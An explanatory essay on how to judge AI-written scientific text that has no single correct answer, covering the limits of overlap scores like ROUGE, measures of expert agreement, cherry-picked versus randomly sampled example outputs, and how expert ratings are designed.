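# Judging AI-written scientific text when there is no single right answer: chosen examples, expert ratings and automatic scores

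## What it means to have no reference answer

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce new text on request. Scientists and companies now use them to write literature reviews, research summaries, peer reviews and hypotheses, and someone has to judge the quality of that writing. Judging the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question is easy because there is a reference answer, a fixed correct answer against which anyone can mark an output. A literature review has no reference answer, because two specialists who read the same papers will write different reviews, and both may be excellent. Producing free-form text for a task with many acceptable answers is called open-ended generation.

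Suppose two systems receive the request "Summarise what is known about caffeine and sleep, with citations." Suppose also that trials show caffeine late in the day shortens sleep. The two systems open their summaries as follows, each with a sound citation.

- Answer A: "Caffeine taken six hours before bed shortens sleep."
- Answer B: "Coffee drunk in late afternoon reduces nightly sleep."

A sleep researcher would accept either. If A is the reference, the traditional method scores B by counting the words the two texts share. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. A and B have eight words each and share only "sleep", so B's ROUGE-1 is 1/8, or 0.125. They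 share no neighbouring pair, so its ROUGE-2 is zero.

The sentence "Caffeine taken six hours before bed lengthens sleep" is false, but it shares seven of its eight words with A (0.875) and five of its seven neighbouring word pairs (0.71). It scores seven times as high on ROUGE-1 as the true sentence. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes both failures in the marking of students' science answers, where a response can reuse the reference's words but reverse the causal relation, and a correct response can use entirely different words.

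### How overlap scores do on real texts

Real summaries are longer than eight words, and longer texts on one subject share more vocabulary, but not enough to make the method reliable. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections of documents, mostly news, for which several people had each written a summary, and scored every human summary against the others of the same document. The average ROUGE-L scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100, even though evaluators normally treat such summaries as the gold standard. The study also ranked systems by BLEU and ROUGE against one person's summaries and then against another's. Except on a collection of extremely short summaries, the two rankings agreed weakly or moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated.

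Expert scientific writing varies at least as visibly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares points raised by different human reviewers of Nature-family papers. The two reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing on the same evidence in only 0.5% of 19,901 pairs of points. Even full agreement can give a low share of matching pairs. If two reviewers each raised the same ten points, only 10 of the 100 pairs between them would match, but that 10% is still far above 0.5%.

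Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on scientific prose in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*. They took 258 paragraphs that scientists had revised in their own articles, wrote two revision instructions for each, and had six models carry out the resulting 516 tasks. The scientists' own revised paragraphs served as the references. They also scored the original paragraphs, unchanged, as if a model had produced them. The unchanged paragraphs scored highest, with a BLEU of 66.0 and a ROUGE-L of 78.3, against 51.7 and 69.5 for the best model. Scientists who revise a paragraph keep most of its words, so the original is closer to the reference than a real rewrite is. A revision tool tuned to these scores would therefore end up leaving text unchanged.

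Jourdan and colleagues also asked ten researchers to compare pairs of revisions. ROUGE-L scores matched the researchers' verdicts (first better, second better, or tie) on 41.4% of pairs, compared with 33.4% for random guessing. But in the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction and the researchers found only one acceptable, similarity to the reference predicted the human choice better than LLM judges (language models prompted to compare the texts) did. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the reference carries information about the change the author wanted.

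Overlap scores can also detect text unrelated to the question. In *RECOM* (2026), five models answered 11,528 questions from Reddit. BLEU and ROUGE reliably separated real answers from answers matched to questions at random, but they barely separated the five models from one another, which is the comparison evaluators usually want.

Developers sometimes recognise the weakness only when it lowers their own system's ranking. *FirstPass* (2026) presents a system that writes peer reviews and scored 0.154 on ROUGE-L, against 0.164 for Llama. The paper attributes Llama's lead to short reviews full of stock reviewing phrases. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt the system's own leads of 0.008 to 0.039 over three other models on the same score.

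A reference answer can still be useful if it is compared with the model's text for meaning instead of shared words. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to list what a good output must contain. For the summary of a legal case, the list includes the cause of action, its statutory basis and the remedy sought. A program extracts each item from the model's text and from an expert's text, and an LLM judge compares the two for meaning, so the model does not lose points for paraphrasing. This method requires an expert-written answer for every task. Ruan and colleagues also chose only tasks for which a well-defined list was possible, and a request for a new hypothesis would hardly meet that condition.

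### Examples, ratings and scores

Where no reference will serve, people fall back on three kinds of evidence, and each suits a different question.

Shown examples are outputs that a developer or critic prints in full for readers to inspect. A single example is enough to show that a system can write a literature review as good as the one printed, or make a mistake as bad. It helps readers judge how often the system does so only if they know how the example was chosen.

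Expert ratings show how good qualified readers find a sample of outputs on particular qualities, and which of two systems they prefer. They are slow to collect. For example, in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025), six specialists spent 105 hours, at 25 dollars an hour, judging summaries on no more than 30 medical topics.

Automatic scores come from the overlap counts above, fact-checking programs that test a text's claims against retrieved evidence, and LLM judges. They can cover thousands of outputs overnight and show whether a measurable property has changed between two versions of a system. To find out whether that property is the one readers care about, somebody has to compare the scores with human judgments.

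### Checkable and judged properties

Some questions about a scientific text have a right answer, such as whether a paper cited in a summary exists and, apart from some borderline cases, whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Anyone with access to the literature and enough patience can check, and if two people disagree, one of them has usually missed something.

Coverage, importance, clarity and novelty are matters of judgement. Whether a summary on caffeine and sleep should devote a paragraph to shift workers depends on who will read it. Answer A is more exact about timing and answer B is plainer, and looking things up will not show which is better. The closest thing to a check on such properties is whether competent people, working separately, reach the same verdict. This is called inter-rater agreement, and it needs a proper measure.

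### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each call 90 of 100 summaries fluent. If they handed out their verdicts blindly at that rate, they would both say "fluent" on 81% of summaries (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "not fluent" on 1%, and so agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

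$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings rather than two sets of verdicts. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 (identical rankings) to −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other). *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) provides two such rankings of six systems that summarise medical literature, one by ROUGE and one by the combined preferences of five raters.

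| Measure | Data | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two experts, 100 summaries: both say "fluent" on 85, both say "not fluent" on 5, split on 10 | (85 + 5) / 100 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | The same verdicts | (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) | 0.44 |
| Kendall's tau | Six systems, ranked by ROUGE and by raters: 8 pairs in the same order, 7 in opposite orders | (8 − 7) / 15 | 0.07 |

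A tau of 0.07 means that the ROUGE ranking and the raters' ranking were almost uncorrelated. The raters' top system came fifth by ROUGE, and the system that came second by ROUGE was last with the raters. With only six systems, though, the comparison is not very reliable, and the raters' ranking was itself uncertain. When Wang and colleagues randomly resampled the raters' judgements 10,000 times, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original. The systems also date from 2022.

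In the same study, two annotators agreed on 87% of verdicts about fluency and 90% of verdicts about the direction of the treatment effect in the human-written summary (the treatment helps, harms, or makes no difference). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 for fluency and 0.85 for direction. By my calculation from these figures, chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement on fluency, where nearly everything gets the same mark, and about a third on direction.

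Agreement tends to be lower on properties that experts have to judge. When four of the experts in Hsu and colleagues' study compared pairs of medical summaries, kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.63 for which summary was more complex, 0.48 for which was clearer, 0.38 for which they preferred and −0.03 for which was more relevant to the topic. In Jourdan and colleagues' study, researchers reached 0.54 on whether a revision followed its instruction and 0.33 on which revision they would put in their own paper. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, agreement between two experts labelling scientific answers averaged 0.48.

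But a low kappa does not prove that a property is a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues' annotators also judged whether a machine-written summary named the same medical outcome as the human-written one. That sounds like a factual question, yet their kappa was only 0.24. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring labels such as "agree" and "partially agree", and clearer instructions can fix that kind of disagreement. It is much less obvious that they could fix the disagreement over relevance, where kappa was −0.03.

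### Agreement about systems and agreement about texts

Two ways of judging can agree on which system is better and still disagree about most of the individual texts. Suppose systems X and Y answer the same ten questions. Experts prefer Y's answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 and X's answers to the other seven. An automatic score is higher for Y's answers to questions 4, 5 and 6 and for X's answers to the other seven. X comes out ahead by the same margin under both methods, but they agree on only four of the ten questions.

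*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the usual formulas. Let $X$ and $Y$ now stand for two tables of scores, one from people and one from a program, with a row for each of $n$ prompts and a column for each system, and let $C$ be any correlation measure, such as Kendall's tau. Then

$$r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}).$$

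Text-level agreement is the average of the correlations between the two sets of scores on each prompt. System-level agreement is the correlation between the two sets after each system's scores have been averaged over all prompts. System-level correlations are generally higher because errors on single texts can cancel out in the averaging. They were higher on the older news summaries in *References Matter*, although many were still weak to moderate when there were few reference summaries.

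Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone choosing which of two models to buy needs system-level agreement. A scientist who wants a program to flag the one bad summary in a batch needs text-level agreement, which a high system-level figure does not guarantee. On individual medical summaries, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and four human-assessed qualities, with values from −0.035 to 0.007.

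System-level figures also rest on few data points, since six systems give only six averages, however many texts each average covers. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared 12 ways of checking automatic scores against people's judgments. Measures that pooled all the texts did best overall, while system-level measures and those that used Kendall's tau did worst. The small number of data points is probably part of the reason.

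### What researchers use

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced how evaluation has changed in natural language generation (NLG), the field that builds text-writing systems. They had several LLMs extract details from 14,171 papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, checked samples by hand, and analysed the 3,334 papers that dealt with generating text. The use of LLM judges grew so quickly that in 2025 more papers used them than used human evaluation. With task, conference and the use of LLM judges held constant, a paper from 2025 was about 14% less likely to report human evaluation than a paper from 2020.

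LLM judges do not appear to have replaced human evaluation. Papers that used an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers that did not, after adjusting for year, task and conference. However, only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge compared its verdicts with human ones.

Researchers still use BLEU and ROUGE. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and attribute part of it to old datasets that supply one reference text per item, which makes an overlap score the quickest thing to compute. The habit is more reasonable for some tasks in their sample, such as machine translation and short question answering, where a reference has more authority than it does for a literature review. But researchers seldom explain what quality the scores are supposed to measure. In 50 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators read closely, the researchers did so for ROUGE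 in 11% of cases.

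## Choosing and showing example outputs

The most direct way to judge a system's writing is to read some of it, so papers and product launches usually include a few example outputs. A single output shows that a system can write an accurate review, or cite a nonexistent paper, but not how often it does either.

Examples also show faults that an average hides. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, argue that ratings and automatic scores estimate average performance on a few broad qualities, but don't show readers the worst cases or the errors behind a middling score. Two systems can both average four out of five for accuracy, one because it gets small details wrong in most reviews and the other because it reverses the main finding in a few. Someone who read ten reviews from each would probably notice the difference.

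Example outputs can sometimes show that an automatic score is unreliable. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) examines a common score that rates a text by how probable its words are according to another language model. Crude programs that produced ungrammatical word lists or repeating loops matched or beat properly trained models on this score and on a simple measure of word variety, although anyone comparing the outputs side by side can tell which ones are English.

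Papers on text generation often don't mention errors in their systems' output. Van Miltenburg and colleagues examined 71 papers that presented text-generating systems at three conferences in the field, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of these, 42 mentioned no errors in the output. Only five contained an error analysis, in which people mark every error in a sample of outputs, sort the errors into categories and count them. In a follow-up, *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues cite a later count that found error analyses in about 23% of papers from 2021. They contrast error analysis with the more common practice of printing a few hand-picked "cherries" and "lemons", meaning good and bad outputs. Survey respondents who had done an error analysis named lack of time and other resources as the main difficulty, though 22 of 23 would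 do another.

### The GPT-2 samples of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, but the announcement is still a useful case because OpenAI published hand-picked samples, much about how it chose them, and later a huge set of unselected samples.

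The GPT-2 sample that people remember continues a human-written opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It reads as a fluent news story, with a named biologist and plausible quotations, but it gives the unicorns four horns. In a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-chosen the samples and so done "some meta-cherry-picking", but judged them "not too unrepresentative" of what the model produced. In the main text, OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and warned that the model could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. OpenAI also listed failures such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water.

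In an archived copy of the announcement, OpenAI labelled each of the eight samples with the number of tries it took, for a total of 70. Three samples came from the first try and one from the second. A homework essay on the American Civil War took five tries and the unicorn text took ten. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each.

If OpenAI's staff stopped at the first good text each time, about one try in nine succeeded. If they generated 25 texts and took their favourite, several of the other 24 may have been nearly as good, in which case the success rate was higher. The labels don't show which method they used. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, captions the unicorn text "Cherry pick of 10 samples", which suggests it was the favourite out of ten.

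The same paper has several pages of unselected samples. Radford and colleagues took random articles that the model had not seen in training, cut them off partway, and printed the continuations written by their smallest and largest models side by side. In one of these, GPT-2 describes a soldier "born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution" who joins the army with his father at age seven. In another, a battle of Poitiers in 1189 drives the Muslims out of Spain. The prose is about as fluent as in the unicorn story, but a story about unicorns has no facts to get wrong, so that example hid the model's factual errors, the fault that would matter most in a scientific summary.

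Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on a large set of factual questions and listed the 30 answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. Of these, 22 (73%) are correct, compared with 4.1% of its answers on the whole set. The caption tells readers how the 30 answers were chosen. Without that information, the list would make the model look about 18 times as accurate as it was.

In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting so that other researchers could do their own counts.

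### How many tries it takes to look good

Suppose that a single output has probability $p$ of being good and that each try is independent of the others. All of $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one good output is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A developer who tries a system ten times will therefore usually get at least one output good enough to print, even if the system fails nine times out of ten.

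| Chance that one output is good | 1 try | 10 tries | 25 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table also shows how strong a printed example is as evidence. A reader may wonder whether a system succeeds half the time or a tenth of the time. A randomly drawn output is five times as likely to be good in the first case (50% against 10%), so a good one is fairly strong evidence for the higher success rate. The best of ten outputs is only about 1.5 times as likely to be good (99.9% against 65%). For the best of 100, the ratio is practically one, so the example no longer helps distinguish the two cases.

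*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of selection among 44 ways to inflate results. One entry describes people who try many prompts and report only the best completion. Selection also inflates scores. Leech and colleagues mention an image recognition test on which training with 10,000 different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's chance choices) and keeping the best produced a spurious gain of 1.82%.

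Printing the best of ten outputs is fair if the system's users will also generate ten texts and keep the best, but the evaluation should then count the users' work. At a success rate of 10%, a scientist has to read ten reviews on average to find a good one, which takes five hours at half an hour each. The scientist also has to recognise the good one. That is easy with a unicorn story but hard with a literature review, because nothing in the text shows that a trial is missing.

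### The choice of prompts

Developers can select which requests to show as well as which outputs. Suppose a developer tries a review-writing system on 20 research topics, and it nearly always succeeds on three of them and nearly always fails on the other 17. The developer shows the first output for each of the three and truthfully labels them "first try". The reader sees three successes out of three, but the success rate over all 20 topics is about 15%.

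*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how selective reporting can make an arbitrary change look like an improvement. The paper describes a collection of data sets for testing programs that classify sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. It includes a section of an imaginary paper about a new method that had a lower error rate than the standard one on all 20 data sets reported. The numbers were real, but the new method was the standard one with the first quarter of each sequence thrown away.

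If a win requires an improvement of at least one percentage point, the method won on 19 of the 85 data sets then in the archive and lost or drew on the other 66. On one data set, accuracy fell by 23 points. Dau and colleagues point out that a reader of such a paper cannot know whether the researchers chose their 20 data sets before or after seeing the results.

Testing on a subset can be acceptable if the reason for choosing it has nothing to do with how well the program performed. For example, one group reported that it tested a slow program on 17 data sets because those had relatively few cases. Likewise, when choosing prompts, using the ten shortest papers because the experts had one day limits the results to short papers, but it doesn't bias a comparison the way picking ten "illustrative" papers can.

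A developer can also make a new system look better by showing its best output beside an ordinary output from a rival. Leech and colleagues list several unfair comparisons of this kind, including spending less effort on the rival's prompts. Radford and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their smallest and largest models the same random openings and printing both continuations.

### Failures chosen by critics: Galactica

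Critics also choose which outputs to show. On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists by summarising papers, solving equations and drafting articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised on Twitter that it would turn a line of text into a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). Users then posted its mistakes. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), they got Galactica to say that land squids exist, dispute global warming and give 29 as the highest prime number. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, and LeCun complained that people had been "casually misusing it".

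Those screenshots prove that Galactica could produce nonsense, but not how often it did. As with good examples, even rare outputs will turn up if enough people try the model. If 10,000 people each type one request and one answer in a thousand is absurd, there will be about ten absurd answers, enough for a news story. Posts about decent answers don't spread as far, though the same article reproduced one from a user who had tried to fool the model and got what he thought was a decent answer.

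LeCun had a point in that the requests were also not typical. Somebody who asks for an article about land squids wants to see the model fail, unlike a chemist who wants a summary of a reaction.

But other failures came from ordinary use. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because its broken and terrible* reports that Galactica credited real scientists with papers that do not exist. Michael Black, a director at a Max Planck institute, said its answers were wrong or biased "in all cases" but sounded authoritative. Unlike a screenshot, his statement covers every case he tried, but without a count, "all" could mean three answers or thirty.

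How much a chosen failure proves depends on the claim it is meant to refute. LeCun had promised relevant references without qualification, so a few invented ones are enough to refute that. If Meta had claimed that 95% of Galactica's references were real, critics would have needed a sample. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code stayed available after the demonstration closed, so critics could have drawn such a sample.

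Chosen failures can also go out of date if a company quietly retrains its model on them. Leech and colleagues call this practice "whack-a-mole" and say the evidence for it is anecdotal. After such retraining, a well-known failure may disappear while others of the same kind remain, so anyone who retests only that one could wrongly conclude that the developer has fixed the problem.

### What a random sample can show

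An uncurated sample is a set of outputs chosen by a rule fixed before anyone looked at them. Readers can use it to estimate a rate, but small samples support weaker conclusions than people expect, especially when they contain no errors.

Suppose an expert reads 30 randomly drawn summaries and finds no serious error in any of them. If the true share of summaries with such an error is $p$, the chance of 30 clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. At $p = 0.1$ that chance is $0.9^{30}$, or 4%. So an error rate of 10% would be a little surprising after this result, and a rate of 5% would not be surprising at all, since it gives 30 clean summaries 21% of the time. The usual convention is to report the highest rate that would still produce the observed result 5% of the time:

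$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and people know it as the rule of three.

| Texts read, none with an error | Error rate still possible (exact) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Someone has to read about 300 summaries and find no serious errors to support a claim that fewer than 1% contain one.

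The bound covers only errors that the reader would catch. If an expert misses half of all errors, 30 clean verdicts are compatible with a true error rate of about 19%. The bound also applies only to the kind of request that was sampled. Finally, it assumes independent draws, and 30 summaries generated from three prompts are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 30.

### Drawing the sample

A sample worth showing is drawn from a clearly defined population of prompts. For a tool already in use, that could be every request users sent in one month. For a new tool, it could be a list of topics compiled by someone outside the development team. Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise evaluators to leave out any case the developers examined while building the system, since the developers have probably already fixed the errors in those cases.

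Next, before generating any texts, the evaluator writes down the rule for drawing prompts and generating outputs. The rule specifies the number of prompts, the random seed for drawing them, the model's settings and the number of outputs per prompt, which should normally be one. It also specifies whether an error message or an empty page counts as an output, because someone who decides this after seeing the results will be tempted to rerun the failures and keep the successes.

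Simple random sampling can miss rare cases that matter. Suppose users sent 400 requests for literature reviews, of which 300 were on well-studied topics, 80 on narrow specialisms and 20 on questions where the trials contradict each other. A random draw of 20 requests has a 35% chance of including none from the last group, where a bad review would do the most harm. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing separately from each group, for example eight, six and six requests respectively.

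A stratified sample needs weights when anyone turns it into a rate. Suppose serious errors appear in one of the eight reviews on well-studied topics, two of the six on narrow specialisms and three of the six on contradictory trials. Counting them together gives six out of 20, or 30%. But the groups make up 75%, 20% and 5% of real requests, so the estimate for all requests is

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 0.20 \times \tfrac{2}{6} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{3}{6} \approx 0.19.$$

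The 19% figure is rough because each group has so few texts. The group results are also worth reporting, because a user who mostly asks about contradictory trials should expect a figure closer to half.

Readers won't read 20 literature reviews in the body of a paper, so authors have to choose which to print. One good way is to have experts rank the 20 without knowing which system wrote them, then print the best, the median and the worst. The median shows readers roughly what they would usually get. The worst needs a caution that the system may produce worse. A sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one output from the system's bottom 5%, but it will almost certainly not include a review as bad as the worst one in a thousand.

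Random sampling gives the least biased picture, but evaluators who want to identify kinds of error, and do not need to know how often they occur, can find more errors per hour of reading with targeted samples. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe two ways to choose these: taking inputs known to be difficult, or taking outputs that already received low scores. Evaluators can use both random and targeted samples, provided they report them separately and calculate error rates only from the random sample.

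### What to disclose

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* opens its appendix of samples with a short statement of how they were chosen, which other papers could copy. The samples are a uniform random draw from a fixed bank of 1,024 outputs, with no manual inspection or filtering and with stray formatting left in. A fuller statement for the literature reviews above might read as follows:

> Users sent 400 requests in March. We drew 20 at random within three groups (8, 6 and 6), using a seed fixed beforehand. The model, version 2.1, wrote one review per request at its default settings on 4 April. Two outside experts ranked the reviews without knowing their origin. We print the reviews ranked 1, 10 and 20 unedited, and the other 17 are in the supplement.

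Knowing how many outputs were generated and who chose among them changes a reader's conclusions most. For some common captions, the table shows how low the success rate on the prompt could be and still yield a good example 5% of the time.

| Caption | Lowest success rate not ruled out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Example output" | None | How many tries and prompts came before it |
| "Best of 100" | 0.05% | How many of the other 99 were good |
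| "Best of 10" | 0.5% | How many of the other nine were good |
| "First try" | 5% | How many other prompts the developer tried |

A developer who adds "six of the ten were acceptable" to the third caption gives readers far more than the printed example does.

### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

Disclosure matters because outsiders can seldom work out how examples were chosen. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for explanations of automated decisions, such as telling a rejected loan applicant that an extra 10,000 euros of income would have changed the result. Many such explanations are often true of the same decision, so a bank can show the one about income and withhold the one showing that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man.

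They simulated a provider who claimed to always report the explanation that changes the fewest facts about the person, but who secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the full list of candidate explanations for the first ten cases found nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 cases showed a discrepancy. At that rate, ten random cases would show no discrepancy 43% of the time.

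Quality scores were not much help in detecting the manipulation either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could use any fact and the other could not use the sensitive ones. The restricted run did better on the provider's own criterion in 25 pairs. Chance differences between runs were large enough to hide the manipulation.

Hinns and colleagues argue more generally that reproducing a result does not rule out selective reporting. If an auditor reruns the stated procedure with the stated seed and gets the same explanation, that shows that the procedure can produce it, but the provider could still have done 50 other runs without reporting them. They therefore put more trust in rules that bind the provider in advance, such as declaring seeds before the runs and averaging results over several seeds, than in trying to detect selection afterwards.

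Their experiments did not involve generated text, where selection is in some ways easier to detect. Anyone with access to the model can enter a published prompt 20 times. If only one of the 20 outputs is as good as the printed one, the printed one was either lucky or selected. This test can detect selection among outputs but not among prompts, because the discarded prompts are not published. The model may also have changed since publication. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 63 commercial AI services, over 60% of which changed substantially in performance over time. With a date and a version number in the caption, readers can at least check whether the test is still possible.

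### Collections of case studies

Scientists who work with AI models increasingly publish their experiences as case studies. In November 2025, OpenAI staff and academic researchers released a collection of examples in which GPT-5 had contributed to ongoing research in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. The contributors described where the model helped and where it fell short. But the collection includes no count of the research problems that scientists took to GPT-5 without getting anything useful, so readers can't calculate how often it helped.

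A Google team reported how many problems it tried as well as its successes. It ran Gemini on about 700 problems marked as open in an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and reported progress on 13. Gemini produced apparently new solutions to five and found existing solutions in the literature for the other eight. That is 1.9% of the problems, or 0.7% counting only the new solutions. Someone who read only the five new solutions, without knowing about the other problems, would have a very different idea of how often Gemini solves an open problem.

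Contributors to the first kind of collection can fairly reply that they misled nobody, because they labelled their examples as case studies. Cherry-picking means choosing outputs because they look good and not saying so. The contributors claimed that a model can do such things, and one verified example is enough to establish that. The examples also include details missing from a table of rates, such as which steps a physicist handed over to the model and which mistakes a human had to catch.

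The reply holds for the collection itself, but less well for how readers use it. A university deciding whether to buy access for its biologists wants to know how many hours the model saves in an ordinary week, and a dozen successes reported by enthusiasts are poor evidence of that. Contributors could provide better evidence with little effort by keeping a log. One might then report, "I took 40 questions to the model over three months, and these are the two that led somewhere." This is still a personal account, and the questions are not a random sample, but it gives the reader a rough success rate.

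A success rate over all the problems tried has limits too. The Erdős problems are not representative of mathematicians' everyday work, and a model that settles 2% of them may still help with most routine lemmas. The figure is also for one model at one date, and models have improved since.

How much a low success rate matters depends on how much effort it takes to check each output. If a computer can verify a proof in minutes, 13 successes in 700 attempts is a good result, because discarding the failures takes almost no effort. Literature reviews can't be checked this way. If only 2% of a system's reviews were sound, a scientist would have to read 50 of them carefully, on average, to find a sound one, and could have written the review in less time.

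## Having experts rate the texts

Once an evaluator has drawn a fair sample of outputs, experts have to judge it. The result depends heavily on who the experts are, which questions the texts answer and what the experts mark. Two studies of systems that write cited answers to research questions show this. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automatic score agrees with experts. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether scientists like OpenScholar's answers as much as answers written by other scientists.

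### Choosing experts and questions

A doctorate in computer science doesn't make someone an expert on every question in the field. A specialist in computer networks can tell whether a report on language models reads clearly, but may not notice that it leaves out the paper that all language model researchers start from.

Hwang and colleagues hired five raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour. Four had doctorates and one a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. In the main experiment, the raters were randomly assigned computer science questions from real users. In the near-expert experiment, the four computer scientists sorted the remaining questions by how close they were to their own field, and each took five that were within or near it. In the deep-expert experiment, all five raters each wrote five new questions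 on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

Experts who rate answers to their own questions know what a full answer should contain. But the questions then reflect the interests of five researchers, and the experts may mark down a good answer that isn't the one they had in mind.

Asai and colleagues had 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and an answer with citations to each, without using language models. The same 12 and four others then compared these answers with machine-written ones. Nobody judged answers to their own questions, because they would have been comparing their own answer with a machine-written one.

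Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing raters by the purpose of the evaluation. Deep experts are needed for criteria that require detailed knowledge, but near-experts may be better for predicting how a general researcher would react to a report.

### Hiding which system wrote the text

Raters who know that a machine wrote one of two answers may rate it lower or higher for that reason. Evaluators therefore remove the systems' names, but a text's layout can also reveal which system wrote it, so Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format.

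The conversion may have harmed Elicit, a commercial literature tool and one of the six systems. Raters tended to rank its reports lower than the automatic score did, and Hwang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the converted format differs from Elicit's own. Comparing a few converted reports with the originals before the rating starts would catch the worst of these problems. This check matters more when evaluators include their own systems in the test, as the institute did with two of the six.

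Length is harder to disguise. In Asai and colleagues' study, the human answers averaged 290 words and six citations, while those from the smaller version of OpenScholar averaged 579 words and 22 citations. After a few pairs, raters could probably guess which was which, especially as most of them had written answers for the same collection.

Raters might also prefer longer answers simply because they are longer. To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o condense 50 answers by the larger version of OpenScholar, which uses GPT-4o, to about 333 words each. Raters preferred the condensed answer to the human one, or called a tie, for 75% of the questions, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length was not the main reason for that version's success. Asai and colleagues didn't run this check on the smaller version.

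The condensed answers also scored 4.6 out of five for coverage, compared with 4.4 for the full-length ones, although a summary can't cover more than the text it summarises. The difference may be due to chance, or raters may give credit for coverage that is easy to see.

### Preferences or separate criteria

A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Hwang and colleagues had raters read three reports on the same question and award them gold, silver and bronze medals by their own idea of quality, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise results, so 200 three-way comparisons produced 600 pairs.

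Preferences suit texts without a reference answer, because it is easier to say which of two reviews is better than to decide whether one deserves a four out of five. They are also easy to collect in large numbers. Zhao's *SciArena* describes a public platform that has gathered more than 20,000 votes from researchers on 47 models' answers to questions about scientific literature.

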